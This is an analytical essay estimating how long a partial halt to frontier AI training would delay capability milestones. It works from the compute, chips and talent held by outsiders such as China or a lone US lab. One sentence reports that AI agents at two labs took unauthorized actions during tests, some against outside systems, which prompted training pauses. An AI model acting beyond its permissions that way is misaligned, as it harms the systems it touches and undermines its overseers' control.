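# How much delay a partial halt to frontier AI would produce, given the share of compute outside it

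## What a partial halt is and what the models estimate

In a partial halt to frontier AI, some developers or states stop training stronger AI models while others stay out or secretly keep training. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and a handful of companies build them. The compliant share is the fraction of the world's AI chips held by those who observe the halt, and the residual share is the rest. Owners of the residual share keep working, so AI progress continues at whatever speed they can manage with their chips, researchers and methods. Delay, the quantity of interest, is the extra calendar time until anyone reaches a stated capability, compared with no halt.

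In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing AI development. According to the statement, every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Whether it makes sense to give in to that pressure depends partly on how much later developers outside a partial halt would reach the same capabilities. A delay of a few months adds little time for safety work, but a partial halt may be worthwhile if it delays them by years.

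### Compute, algorithms and effective compute

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes frontier progress to compute, algorithms and data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train one model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), estimates that a training run of 10^22 FLOP would take 16 Nvidia H100 chips about a week. Forecasters also use the H100 as a unit, converting the processing performance of all AI chips into H100-equivalents (H100e), as AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* does.

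Research compute is a wider category that includes experiments, running AI systems that do research, and training new models, but not serving customers. Developers can move chips from one use to another, so comparing raw chip counts is misleading. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents an economist's model of rivals who restrain AI development. In the model, the leader at full speed puts half its compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and the rest into serving customers. If an outsider had a tenth of the leader's chips and served no customers, it would have a fifth of the leader's research compute.

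Better methods and data yield more capability from the same chips. Algorithmic progress is usually defined as the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses this definition and also considers how much more capability a fixed compute budget yields each year. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency, so it accounts for both hardware and methods.

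Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute on a model this year, and by next year better methods cut the compute needed for any given capability to a third. The same 100 units will then do the work of 300 today. If the developer also has five times the hardware, it can use 500 units, which will do the work of 1,500. If its hardware stayed fixed but methods kept improving at the same rate, its effective compute would still triple every year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives similar rates, with the training compute of the largest models growing about 5 times a year and algorithmic efficiency growing 2 to 6 times a year.

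Estimates of how fast methods improve vary widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50, and Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates from 3 to 60. Better methods may also not benefit everyone equally. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 percent of the efficiency gains it measures (on a logarithmic scale) to two changes that help more the larger the training run. If so, an outsider with few chips could copy all of the leader's methods and still gain less from them. The evidence for this is thin because, as Epoch AI points out, the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and the conclusion extrapolates from them to 10^23.

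### Who stays outside

Proposals for a halt differ in what participants give up. Barnett describes a regime that bans training runs above a compute threshold, gathers AI chips into monitored data centers, and restricts research that would weaken the threshold. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that a threshold with no limit on research would not pause AI, because data and algorithms would keep improving beneath it.

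A whole state may stay outside the halt. Finke works with a case in which the NATO members and China sign and only states with much less capacity do not. The events of September 2026 suggest a harder case, in which China stays outside. Within nine hours on one Saturday, the heads of Anthropic, SpaceX and OpenAI and the chair of Google DeepMind endorsed a slower pace of development, but Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, observed that nothing similar was happening in China. A large state outside the halt has its own chips, its own researchers and a government that may want them used.

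A halt is also partial if a single company stays outside while its competitors stop. Something like this happened on a small scale in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Both acted after their AI agents took unauthorized actions during tests, some against outside systems (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Neither pause bound anyone else. Before these incidents, according to Lawfare, Anthropic had made a broader offer, saying it expected to slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A company that keeps training can hire from the firms that have stopped and perhaps rent the chips they no longer need, so its share of compute may be larger a year into the halt than at the start.

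A signatory could also cheat in secret. Anthropic argued, in remarks reported by Quartz, that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and that whoever continues while others pause could take the lead. Barnett writes that a covert project might get its hardware from smuggled chips, stockpiles that a state builds up before the halt, or military data centers closed to inspectors. But few people can advance the frontier, and a government that recruited them into a hidden program would risk somebody noticing. Modelers therefore usually assume that a covert project would be small, as in the estimates for Plan A, a halt between the United States and China proposed by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

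### Delay, raw lead, catch-up time and slowdown factor

Four quantities matter when discussing a partial halt, and people often use one where they need another. A hypothetical leader and follower show how much the four can differ.

In a simple example, the leader has 60 points of capability and gains 5 a month. Without a halt, it reaches the milestone of 110 points in 10 months. The follower has 30 points and also gains 5 a month, mostly by copying what the leader has already worked out. The leader had 30 points six months ago, so its raw lead is six months.

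Now suppose the leader stops. The follower has less compute and would gain only 1.25 points a month from its own research, so each step would take it four times as long as it took the leader. This ratio is the slowdown factor, N = 4. The follower moves faster than this at first because it can still learn from 30 points' worth of the leader's work. Its pace drops toward 1.25 points a month as there is less left to copy. If it catches up after 11 months, this catch-up time is nearly twice the raw lead.

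From then on the follower has nobody to copy. The last 50 points take 40 months, and it passes the milestone in month 51. Without the halt the leader would have passed it in month 10, so the delay is 41 months. In general, for a simple case like this one,

delay = catch-up time + (N − 1) × the time the leader still needed,

which here gives 11 + 3 × 10 = 41. The formula holds only if the leader stays stopped until the follower arrives and N stays constant. A follower whose stock of chips grew in the meantime would arrive earlier.

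The difference between these quantities matters for policy. In the essay that set off the September endorsements, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, treated the American lead over China as the limit on how far democracies can slow down, as Berkowitz reported. Finke puts that lead at around seven months. If that is a raw lead, the leader could stop for longer than seven months before losing first place. In Gan's main calibration, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to reach a leader that has stopped. Gan took both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so they illustrate the gap between raw lead and catch-up time but don't measure it. Neither the lead nor the catch-up time is a delay, because when the follower catches up, the world has only returned to the capability the leader had on the day it stopped.

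### Why the fastest remaining program sets the date

A milestone counts as reached when anyone reaches it, so its date depends on the earliest arrival among all programs still running, not on the average pace of AI research worldwide. The first program to arrive may not be the one improving fastest, because a slow program that starts close to the frontier can beat a quicker one that starts far behind. Participants in the halt also count if the rules let them keep improving models below a compute threshold, or if the halt ends before an outsider reaches the milestone.

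After a partial halt, the compute behind the fastest program depends on how the remaining compute is divided as well as how much remains. Stopping 90 percent of the world's compute does not imply that progress continues at 10 percent of its former speed, because no single developer had all the compute before the halt. Suppose the leader held 20 percent of it, and every developer devotes the same fraction of its compute to research. If the outsiders pool their 10 percent in one program, that program has half the compute the old leader had. If ten companies hold 1 percent each and do not cooperate, the strongest has a twentieth of the old leader's compute, which is a tenth of what the pooled program would have.

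The chips might not be pooled, because they may be in different countries under owners who distrust each other. Better techniques for distributed training, in which separate clusters work on one model, would remove part of the technical obstacle, and Barnett counts them among the developments that could defeat a compute threshold. If the pooled program got half as much useful research out of each chip as the old leader did, its 10 percent would be equivalent to 5 percent, putting it at a quarter of the leader's former level instead of half. Even an exact compute figure would not determine the program's speed, because a program with half the research compute does not necessarily progress half as fast.

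### The common form of the models

The models differ a good deal in their details, but they share a skeleton. The inputs describe each program still running: its share of compute, how efficiently it uses that compute, how fast the compute grows, and how much the program gains through diffusion, meaning progress that comes from the leader's published, leaked or copied work. A law of progress turns these inputs into a speed at every moment. Adding up the speed over time gives the date at which the program reaches a chosen milestone. The modeler does this once with the halt and once without it, and subtracts:

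delay = earliest arrival with the halt − earliest arrival without it.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give about the plainest example, although their subject is a slowdown in spending and not a halt. They write C for training compute, E for the compute that goes into experiments, and A for the multiplier that better algorithms supply, so that effective compute is A × C. Their law of progress is

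dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

The left side of the equation is the speed at which algorithms improve. More experiments raise it, and λ sets by how much. A positive β means that each further proportional gain in efficiency is harder to find than the last. The milestone is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. In the model, the steady growth of both compute and task length between 2019 and 2025 implies that the two growth rates are proportional, so halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of task length. Under OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028, month-long tasks arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, a delay of four years. Both dates extend an older trend, so the gap between them is more useful than either date.

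In that law, only experimental compute drives algorithmic progress, so the law excludes by assumption a burst of progress from AI systems that do the research themselves. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) allows for such a burst by adding human labor and a fraction f of research tasks that AI can do. People then concentrate on the remaining tasks, and their effective labor grows by a factor of 1/(1 − f), which is twofold when AI handles half the tasks and tenfold when it handles 90 percent. The capability frozen at the start of a partial halt therefore matters, because outsiders who already have AI systems that are good at research begin with more effective labor than their headcount alone would give them. Gan's model has a similar feedback and adds a rival, whose speed is the sum of its own research and a diffusion term proportional to the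 gap.

Each of these laws starts from a reduction factor, k, which is the leading developer's research compute before the halt divided by the strongest outsider's. The reference case sets k = 10, which would apply if the leader had research compute of 1 million H100e and the strongest outsider had 100,000. The value of k does not determine the compliant share, because the number of outsiders can vary. If the leader had 20 percent of the world's compute and both developers devote the same fraction to research, the strongest outsider has 2 percent, but there could be one outsider of that size or five.

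The slowdown factor N depends on both k and how research speed scales with compute. Gan assumes a research elasticity (ε) of one half, which means that speed rises with the square root of compute. For k = 10, N is then about 3.2, so a gain that took the leader one year would take the outsider a little over three. If speed were proportional to compute, N would be 10 and the same gain would take the outsider ten years.

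## Measuring the compute and talent that stay outside the halt

The reference case simply assumes that k = 10. For a real halt, a modeler has to work k out from chip counts, adjusting for how the outsiders' chips are divided, how many chips serve customers and how well they perform:

k = (L × r) / (S × p × s × q).

L is the leader's compute before the halt, and r is the fraction of L that the leader used for research. S is all the compute outside the halt, p is the fraction of S that the strongest program controls, and s is the fraction of that program's compute that goes to research. The last term, q, is how much useful research the program gets from one H100e compared with the leader.

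L and S can be chip counts or shares of the world total, as long as both use the same measure. Suppose the leader had 12 percent of world compute and put half of it, or 6 percent, into research. The outsiders hold 10 percent. The strongest of them has a quarter of that, or 2.5 percent, and also puts half into research, or 1.25 percent. If its chips are 80 percent as useful as the leader's, its research compute is equivalent to 1 percent, so k = 6.

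### What the leading developer has

By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e of AI compute worldwide, according to Epoch AI. If chips take three months to go from sale to operation, about 16 million H100e were running. Citing Epoch AI's analysis, clawdbytes (2026) reports that OpenAI used roughly 1.7 million of these, or 10 to 15 percent of the operating total. The analysis started from the 1.9 gigawatts of data center power that OpenAI disclosed. Fifteen percent of the operating total would be 2.4 million H100e.

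Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100e, more than any other company, but its lab Google DeepMind used slightly under half. If a fifth of Google's chips were not yet running, the same share as worldwide, DeepMind had a little under 2 million H100e.

Chip ownership is a poor guide to L. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own 71 percent of the world's AI compute, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly everything they use. A model based on ownership would assign those two labs almost no compute and assign DeepMind twice what it uses. Estimates of use also depend on accounting choices. Partners such as Microsoft run some of a developer's models on compute that the developer may be unable to move to research, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* warns that how this compute is counted may change a developer's estimate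 by around 10 to 25 percent.

The calculations below use a value of 2 million H100e for L, with a range of 1.7 to 2.4 million, and one half for r. The value of r comes from Gan's model and is an assumption, not a measurement. The leader's research compute is then 1 million H100e, as in the reference case.

### What China has

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the fullest public count, adds up chips from every source and estimates that China has 2.8 million H100e, with a 90 percent interval from 1.8 to 4.8 million, or about 14 percent of the 20 million sold. A colleague at ChinaTalk separately estimated how much compute China would need to train and serve its models and got nearly the same number.

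| Source of China's compute | Median (H100e) | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |

ChinaTalk's count includes chips that have burned out or that nobody has installed yet, so comparing it with an American lab's operating compute makes China look somewhat stronger than it is.

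Published estimates of the ratio of US to Chinese AI compute differ a good deal. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found about 75 percent of AI supercomputer performance in the United States and 15 percent in China, a ratio of five. Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, from November 2026, uses seven, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, uses nine. Part of the disagreement may come from how chips that China rents in other countries are counted. The rest of the world has six times China's compute if those chips count as China's, and ten times if they count toward the countries where they are located.

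Smuggled chips are the hardest part of the compute in China to count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled through 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3 percent of the world's compute and a third of China's, excluding what China rents abroad. At the top of the interval, most of the compute in China would be smuggled.

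Epoch AI made this estimate in two ways. The first used evidence from the export side, starting with indictments and press investigations that together allege nearly 300,000 H100e of diverted or missing chips. Two cases, involving the server maker Supermicro and the cloud company Megaspeed, account for about nine tenths of that total. Epoch lowered the total to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it to account for undetected cases, assuming that authorities and reporters find about a quarter of the trade (anywhere from 10 to 80 percent). The resulting median was 530,000 H100e. The second estimate used evidence from the Chinese side, multiplying the number of gray-market sellers by the volume each handles, and came to 700,000 H100e.

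The two sides agree fairly well, but both depend on guesses about what nobody has seen. One new case can also change the result noticeably, as when the Supermicro case raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) put the value of restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese hands at $10 billion. At the prices in the two big cases, that would buy 560,000 to 650,000 H100e, which is close to Epoch AI's median.

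The amount of rented compute is even less certain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100e, with the low end more likely. According to a forecast in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), access will grow from about 1 million H100e in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese labs can use these chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances causes delays. That reason seems weak, since the heavy data traffic in a training run stays inside the data center.

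For a partial halt, it matters more who controls the data centers. Most of the compute that Chinese companies use abroad is in Southeast Asia, and much of the rest is in America and Europe. If the host countries join the halt, or the United States can force cloud companies to cut off their Chinese customers, China would lose about a third of its compute on the first day. The US Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access in November 2026 that the United States could build on.

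### What the chips can do

An H100e measures a chip's peak arithmetic speed. It leaves out memory, utilisation (the fraction of the peak that a real job achieves) and the speed of interconnect (the links that let many chips work on one job). By peak speed, Huawei's Ascend 910C, the most important Chinese chip, is worth 0.76 H100e. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* reports that DeepSeek's researchers found it performs 60 percent as well as an H100. A program that ran only on 910Cs would therefore get about 0.79 of the useful work that its H100e count suggests. Chinese-made chips are a little under half of the stock inside China, so the correction for the whole country is smaller, and q is about 0.9.

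Software could lower q. Epoch AI describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as buggy, unstable and poorly documented. But Chinese developers are getting some large jobs to run. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Even if all of them were 910Cs, the cluster would equal only 38,000 H100e.

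The H100e measure can also understate China's compute. Nvidia's H20, designed to comply with export controls, counts for just 0.15 H100e, but its large memory makes it good at serving models to customers. China bought about 1.5 million of them. A Chinese company could serve its users with H20s and keep its stronger chips for research, which would raise s.

A large training run is easiest when the chips are in one place, and China has no site close in size to the largest American ones. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is probably among the country's largest. They counted cooling units in satellite images, calculated how much power the buildings could draw, and assumed the racks held the chips Huawei had been selling four months earlier. Their estimate for November 2026 was 81,000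 H100e, with a 90 percent interval from 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center, has 1.1 million H100e, about 14 times as much.

The Horinger site has roughly as much compute as the world's largest site had in August 2024, which was 80,000 H100e in Epoch AI's data. The compute of the largest site has since doubled every seven months. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that Horinger will grow to 141,000 H100e by early 2028.

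The ratio of 14 between single sites is not a value of k, because research consists largely of experiments much smaller than the biggest training run, and a lab can spread those over many sites. The Horinger comparison is most useful for showing how scattered China's chips are. Housing the 2 million H100e inside the country would take about 25 campuses of that size.

### Installed chips and new ones

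China looks much weaker when measured by the compute it adds each year than by its installed stock, which is more than a tenth of everyone else's. Feith cites figures from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, which project that in 2026 the United States will produce compute equal to 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips, and Huawei between 62,000 and 160,000. On that basis, China adds 1 to 2 percent as much as the United States. Other estimates for Huawei are higher. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, put its total output at about 4 percent of Nvidia's.

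Installed stock is the right measure on the day a halt starts, because k compares the outsider's compute with what the leader had before the halt. New production then determines how fast k falls. A B300 equals about 2.5 H100e, so Huawei's output in 2026 comes to between 155,000 and 400,000 H100e, which adds 8 to 20 percent to a stock of 2 million. If imports stopped and production stayed at that level, a k of 5.6 would fall to around 5 after a year.

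It could fall faster later. High-bandwidth memory has been Huawei's main constraint, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, though Nvidia will also get more compute from each unit of memory. Exports would have a larger effect. McGuire considers a case in which Nvidia sells China three million H200s in one year. An H200 has about the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so those sales would more than double the compute in China. A halt agreed after such sales would start from a much lower k than one agreed before them.

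### China outside a halt that binds the United States and its allies

In this case the allies cut off rented compute, and China keeps what is inside its borders. Taking Epoch AI's median for smuggling and ChinaTalk's for the other sources gives S = 2.0 million H100e. Adding the low ends of the three intervals gives 1.2 million, and adding the high ends gives 3.3 million.

The hardest quantity to estimate is p, the fraction of China's compute under one program. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. If the American lab has 2 million H100e, the Chinese one has about 570,000, which is a fifth of China's total including rented chips. The AI Futures Project's 2025 essay *Why America Wins* gives China 15 percent of world compute and says that DeepSeek barely has 1 percent, which makes p about one fifteenth. In the scenario it discusses,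 the Chinese government gathers 10 of those 15 percentage points into a single national project, which raises p to two thirds.

In the table, every program puts half its compute into research.

| | China strong | Central | China weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's compute, L | 1.7 million | 2.0 million | 2.4 million |
| Compute inside China, S | 3.3 million | 2.0 million | 1.2 million |
| Fraction in the strongest program, p | 2/3 | 1/5 | 1/15 |
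| Usefulness of each H100e, q | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Outsider's research compute | 1.1 million | 180,000 | 32,000 |
| k | 0.8 | 5.6 | 38 |

The outer columns are extreme because every uncertain quantity would have to err in the same direction. Changing one input at a time from the central column is more informative. Varying p across its whole range moves k from 1.7 to 17, while varying S across its whole range moves k only from 3.4 to 9.3. Varying only the smuggling estimate across Epoch AI's interval moves k from 3.8 to 6.7. Whether Beijing would pool its companies' chips therefore affects k more than how many chips it has, and satellite images and indictments won't show whether it would pool them.

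The reference value of 10 for k implies that China's strongest program has about a ninth of the country's chips. That is plausible if the companies stay separate, but 10 is much too high for a national project, which would also have less reason to keep serving customers. Parrack considers a case in which China puts half of all its compute into AI research. If one program did this with the chips inside China, it would have the equivalent of 900,000 H100e, and k would be 1.1. Parrack writes that each American frontier lab could match such an effort with a small fraction of its own compute. That looks too optimistic on the end-2025 figures, because even the largest lab would need nearly half of its compute.

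Pooling the chips would be difficult, though. Two thirds of the chips inside China would fill about 16 sites of Horinger's size, and the owners would have to make different kinds of chips and software work together. If these difficulties halved the useful research from each chip, the national project's k would rise from 1.7 to 3.3, still well below the reference value.

### One American company outside a halt that binds the rest

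If every developer in the world stops except one American company, k depends on which company continues. If it was already the leader, k = 1 and its research compute is unchanged. If it is OpenAI, with 1.7 million H100e against a leader's 2 million, k is about 1.2. Epoch AI's report on smuggling puts xAI at roughly 660,000 H100e at the end of 2025, which makes k about 3. Anthropic's k is between those of OpenAI and xAI, or close to OpenAI's, since Epoch AI's total for the three companies was just under 4 million H100e.

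These ratios go out of date quickly. SpaceX has since acquired xAI, and Colossus 2 alone now has more compute than xAI had in total at the end of 2025. But measurement error matters much less than who owns the chips. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google. If the halt binds these cloud companies too, they can stop renting to the holdout. If OpenAI lost nine tenths of its chips, it would have 170,000 H100e left, and k would be about 12.

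If the halt applies only to developers, the cloud companies will have idle chips, and the one developer outside the halt will want to rent them. If that developer were OpenAI and it took over everything Anthropic and xAI had been using, it would have nearly 4 million H100e. Then k would be about 0.5, meaning OpenAI would have twice the research compute that the leader had before the halt. Google could reach the same level without renting, by giving DeepMind the rest of its own operating chips.

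The holdout could also move compute from customers to research. If OpenAI put 90 percent of its original chips on research, its k would be 0.65, though it would give up much of the income that pays the rent. A halt meant to slow a lone American company may therefore do very little unless it covers the five companies that own most of the world's compute.

### Where the researchers are

A company or country outside the halt needs people as well as chips, and k doesn't include them. The evidence on where frontier researchers work is much worse than the evidence on chips, and observers disagree about who is ahead. McGuire writes that China equals or surpasses the United States in research talent. According to TIME, the United States has the larger share of top people. Recorded Future, a security intelligence company, judged in May 2025 that the international talent pool probably still favored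 the United States because of its elite universities and an advantage in immigration that was already declining (Recorded Future, 2025). That advantage has kept shrinking. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* that Stanford's AI Index for 2026 found the flow of technology experts into the country was falling to a very low level.

Some of this disagreement is about what to count. China leads the world in AI publications and patents, according to the same Stanford report, but a frontier lab may keep its most valuable methods unpublished, so counting papers gives its staff too little weight. Head counts treat every researcher alike, although a few hundred people who have trained frontier models may matter more than thousands who have only read about training them.

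A count taken before the halt may also be wrong soon afterward. Many researchers from China work in American labs, and *America and China* attributes this to higher salaries, talented colleagues and access to much more compute. A halt would end that access to compute, at least for frontier work, and some of these researchers might go home and take what they know with them.

Head counts also don't show how many chips each researcher has. If a leader has 1,000 researchers and 1 million H100e for research, and an outsider has 500 researchers and 180,000 H100e, the outsider has half as many people, but each can run only about a third as many experiments. The gap widens when AI systems do part of the research, because, as Parrack points out, the side with more compute can then also run more AI researchers. Surveys of where researchers work don't count these AI researchers.

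## Converting a compute gap into a time lag

The simplest model turns k into a length of time using one other number, g, the factor by which effective compute grows each year. Suppose the leader has X units of effective compute on the day of the halt. Without the halt it would have X × g^t after t years. The outsider starts with X / k and, if it grows at the same rate, has X × g^t / k after t years. It reaches every level later than the leader would have, and the lag τ is the time it needs to grow by a factor of k:

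g^τ = k, so τ = ln k / ln g.

If effective compute doubled every year, an outsider with an eighth of the leader's would need three doublings, so it would be three years behind.

The model assumes that capability depends only on effective compute, that the outsider starts with algorithms as good as the leader's, and that both put the same fraction of their research compute into their largest training run. If the outsider's algorithms were half as efficient, k would double.

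### The reference case

Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, so g = 15. For k = 10 the lag is 2.30 / 2.71 = 0.85 years, or about ten months. For k = 30 it is 1.3 years. Tripling the gap adds only five months because the lag grows with the logarithm of k, so errors in counting chips have a limited effect on the estimate. In the previous section, k for China ranged from 1.7 to 17 depending on how far Beijing pooled its companies' chips, which gives a lag of about two to thirteen months.

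The lag changes a good deal if the outsider can't get more chips. Its compute stays fixed and only its algorithms improve, so it takes ln 10 / ln 3 = 2.1 years to close a tenfold gap, or 3.1 years for k = 30.

These longer figures are catch-up times, and the delay is even longer if the outsider stays frozen. The 0.85-year figure is both a catch-up time and a delay, because the outsider in that case grows as fast as the leader would have.

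### A one-off gap and a lower growth rate

Let h be the yearly growth of the outsider's effective compute, and T the number of years the leader still needed to reach the milestone. The outsider has to multiply its effective compute by k to match the leader, and then by g^T to reach the milestone. Subtracting the T years the leader would have taken gives

delay = ln k / ln h + (ln g / ln h − 1) × T.

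This is the general formula from the first section, with N = ln g / ln h. If h = g, the second term is zero and the delay is the same for every milestone. If h is smaller than g, the delay grows with each further year of progress the leader would have made. With frozen compute, N is 2.5, so each such year adds about a year and a half.

The table uses k = 10 and threefold algorithmic progress, and assumes the leader's training compute would have kept growing fivefold. The 20 percent growth in the third row is the upper estimate of how much Huawei's 2026 output would add to the chips inside China.

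| Outsider's compute after the halt | Years to match the leader's last level | Delay, milestone 1 year away | Delay, milestone 3 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 5× a year | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Grows 2.6× a year | 1.1 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Grows 20 percent a year | 1.8 | 2.9 | 5.1 |
| Frozen | 2.1 | 3.6 | 6.5 |

For distant milestones, the growth rate of the outsider's compute matters more than the initial gap. An outsider with k = 30 whose compute keeps growing fivefold a year reaches every milestone 1.3 years late. An outsider with k = 3 and frozen compute needs one year to reach the frontier's level at the time of the halt, but if a milestone was three years away without the halt, it gets there 5.4 years late. In this model, a halt that cuts off the supply of new chips would therefore delay distant milestones more than one that starts from a larger gap but lets the outsider keep buying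 chips.

Forecasts of slower AI investment show the same widening. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds about a year between planning a project and deploying the result. A lab can rent a few hundred chips almost at once, but a very large data center takes one to three years to build, and a new chip factory takes four to five. In Epoch's extrapolation from OpenAI's spending, these delays together push a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035.

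In the forecast by Whitfill and colleagues, the four-year delay for month-long tasks grows to seven years if the AI systems must succeed 80 percent of the time instead of 50 percent. The more reliable systems would have come later anyway, so more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period. The delays also grow if extra compute brings diminishing returns, in which case week-long tasks at 50 percent reliability slip by seven years instead of two.

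### Current growth rates

The fivefold figure for training compute is still close to the best measurement. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, puts growth at 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of 4 to 6. Across that interval, the lag for k = 10 ranges only from 0.93 to 0.80 years. However, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports few data on the training compute of closed models after early 2025.

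The supply of chips is growing more slowly than in 2023. The computing power sold each quarter grew roughly 6 times that year and has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Growth may have slowed further, but Epoch AI finds that this change is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations. Total capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

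Training compute could grow faster than the chip supply because the leading labs took a growing share of the world's chips. OpenAI went from about 100,000 H100e at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later, roughly fourfold growth a year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. That can't go on for long. Epoch AI calculates that if two labs with a combined fifth of world compute quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, they will hold about 80 percent of it within five years.

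Developers have also lengthened training runs by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and this source of growth is running out too. Epoch AI expects runs to reach about nine months around 2027, and runs longer than that stop making economic sense. Without the increase in training time, fivefold annual growth would have been about 3.6-fold.

A modeler looking several years ahead might therefore replace 5 with 2.6. The next table shows ln k / ln h with this change and with Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold algorithmic progress instead of threefold.

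| Growth in compute | Algorithmic progress | Years for k = 10 | Years for k = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 3× | 0.85 | 1.3 |
| 2.6× | 3× | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| None | 3× | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| 5× | 10× | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| 2.6× | 10× | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| None | 10× | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Slower chip growth lengthens the outsider's lag by about a third at threefold algorithmic progress. But it would also have slowed the leader, so it doesn't always lengthen the delay. For example, an outsider with frozen compute reaches the milestone three years away in the earlier table after 9.5 years, regardless of chip supply elsewhere. If the leader's compute would have grown only 2.6-fold, the leader would have needed four years instead of three, so the delay falls from 6.5 years to 5.5.

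Faster algorithmic progress shortens the lag, especially for an outsider whose compute is frozen, because algorithms are then its only source of growth. For k = 10, raising annual algorithmic progress from threefold to tenfold cuts the catch-up time from about two years to one. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match an existing capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025. At those rates, catching up would take seven to ten months. Progress may be slower once the outsider passes the leader's last model, because reaching a new capability may be harder than matching an existing one.

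The formula fits the recent past fairly well. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes many Chinese developers as having around ten times less compute than frontier companies. For a gap of that size, the two fivefold rows give a lag of seven to ten months. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. However, Chinese developers could copy American ones during those years.

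### Whether the outsider's algorithms keep improving

All these figures assume that the outsider's algorithms improve after the halt as fast as the frontier's did before. The frontier's algorithms improved while several large labs ran experiments on rapidly growing stocks of chips and learned from each other. After the halt, an outsider with a tenth of the research compute might have to do the same work alone.

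With a tenth of the compute, the outsider has to run fewer or smaller experiments, which is a serious handicap. Epoch AI points out that labs spend most of their compute on experiments, and that even MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers that can copy from the frontier, spend much more on experiments than on final training runs.

Labs limited to smaller experiments can miss the best ideas. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older one called the LSTM. In the experiments of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, as Epoch AI reads them, a modern Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an LSTM in runs of 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. A lab with only enough compute for the smaller runs would have seen a much smaller advantage. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a University of Chicago team's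 literature review and small-scale tests, which found that the largest advances had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate.

An outsider with frozen compute faces a further problem, because part of the measured algorithmic progress may have come from the growth of compute itself. If a developer keeps the same Transformer design for years but trains it with more compute each time, the design's efficiency relative to an LSTM rises by about 63 percent a year in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, without any new invention. This gain stops growing if the developer's compute does. The paper also estimates that at 10^16 FLOP, all the algorithmic progress from 2012 to 2023 may have improved efficiency by a factor of only 20, or about 1.3 times a year.

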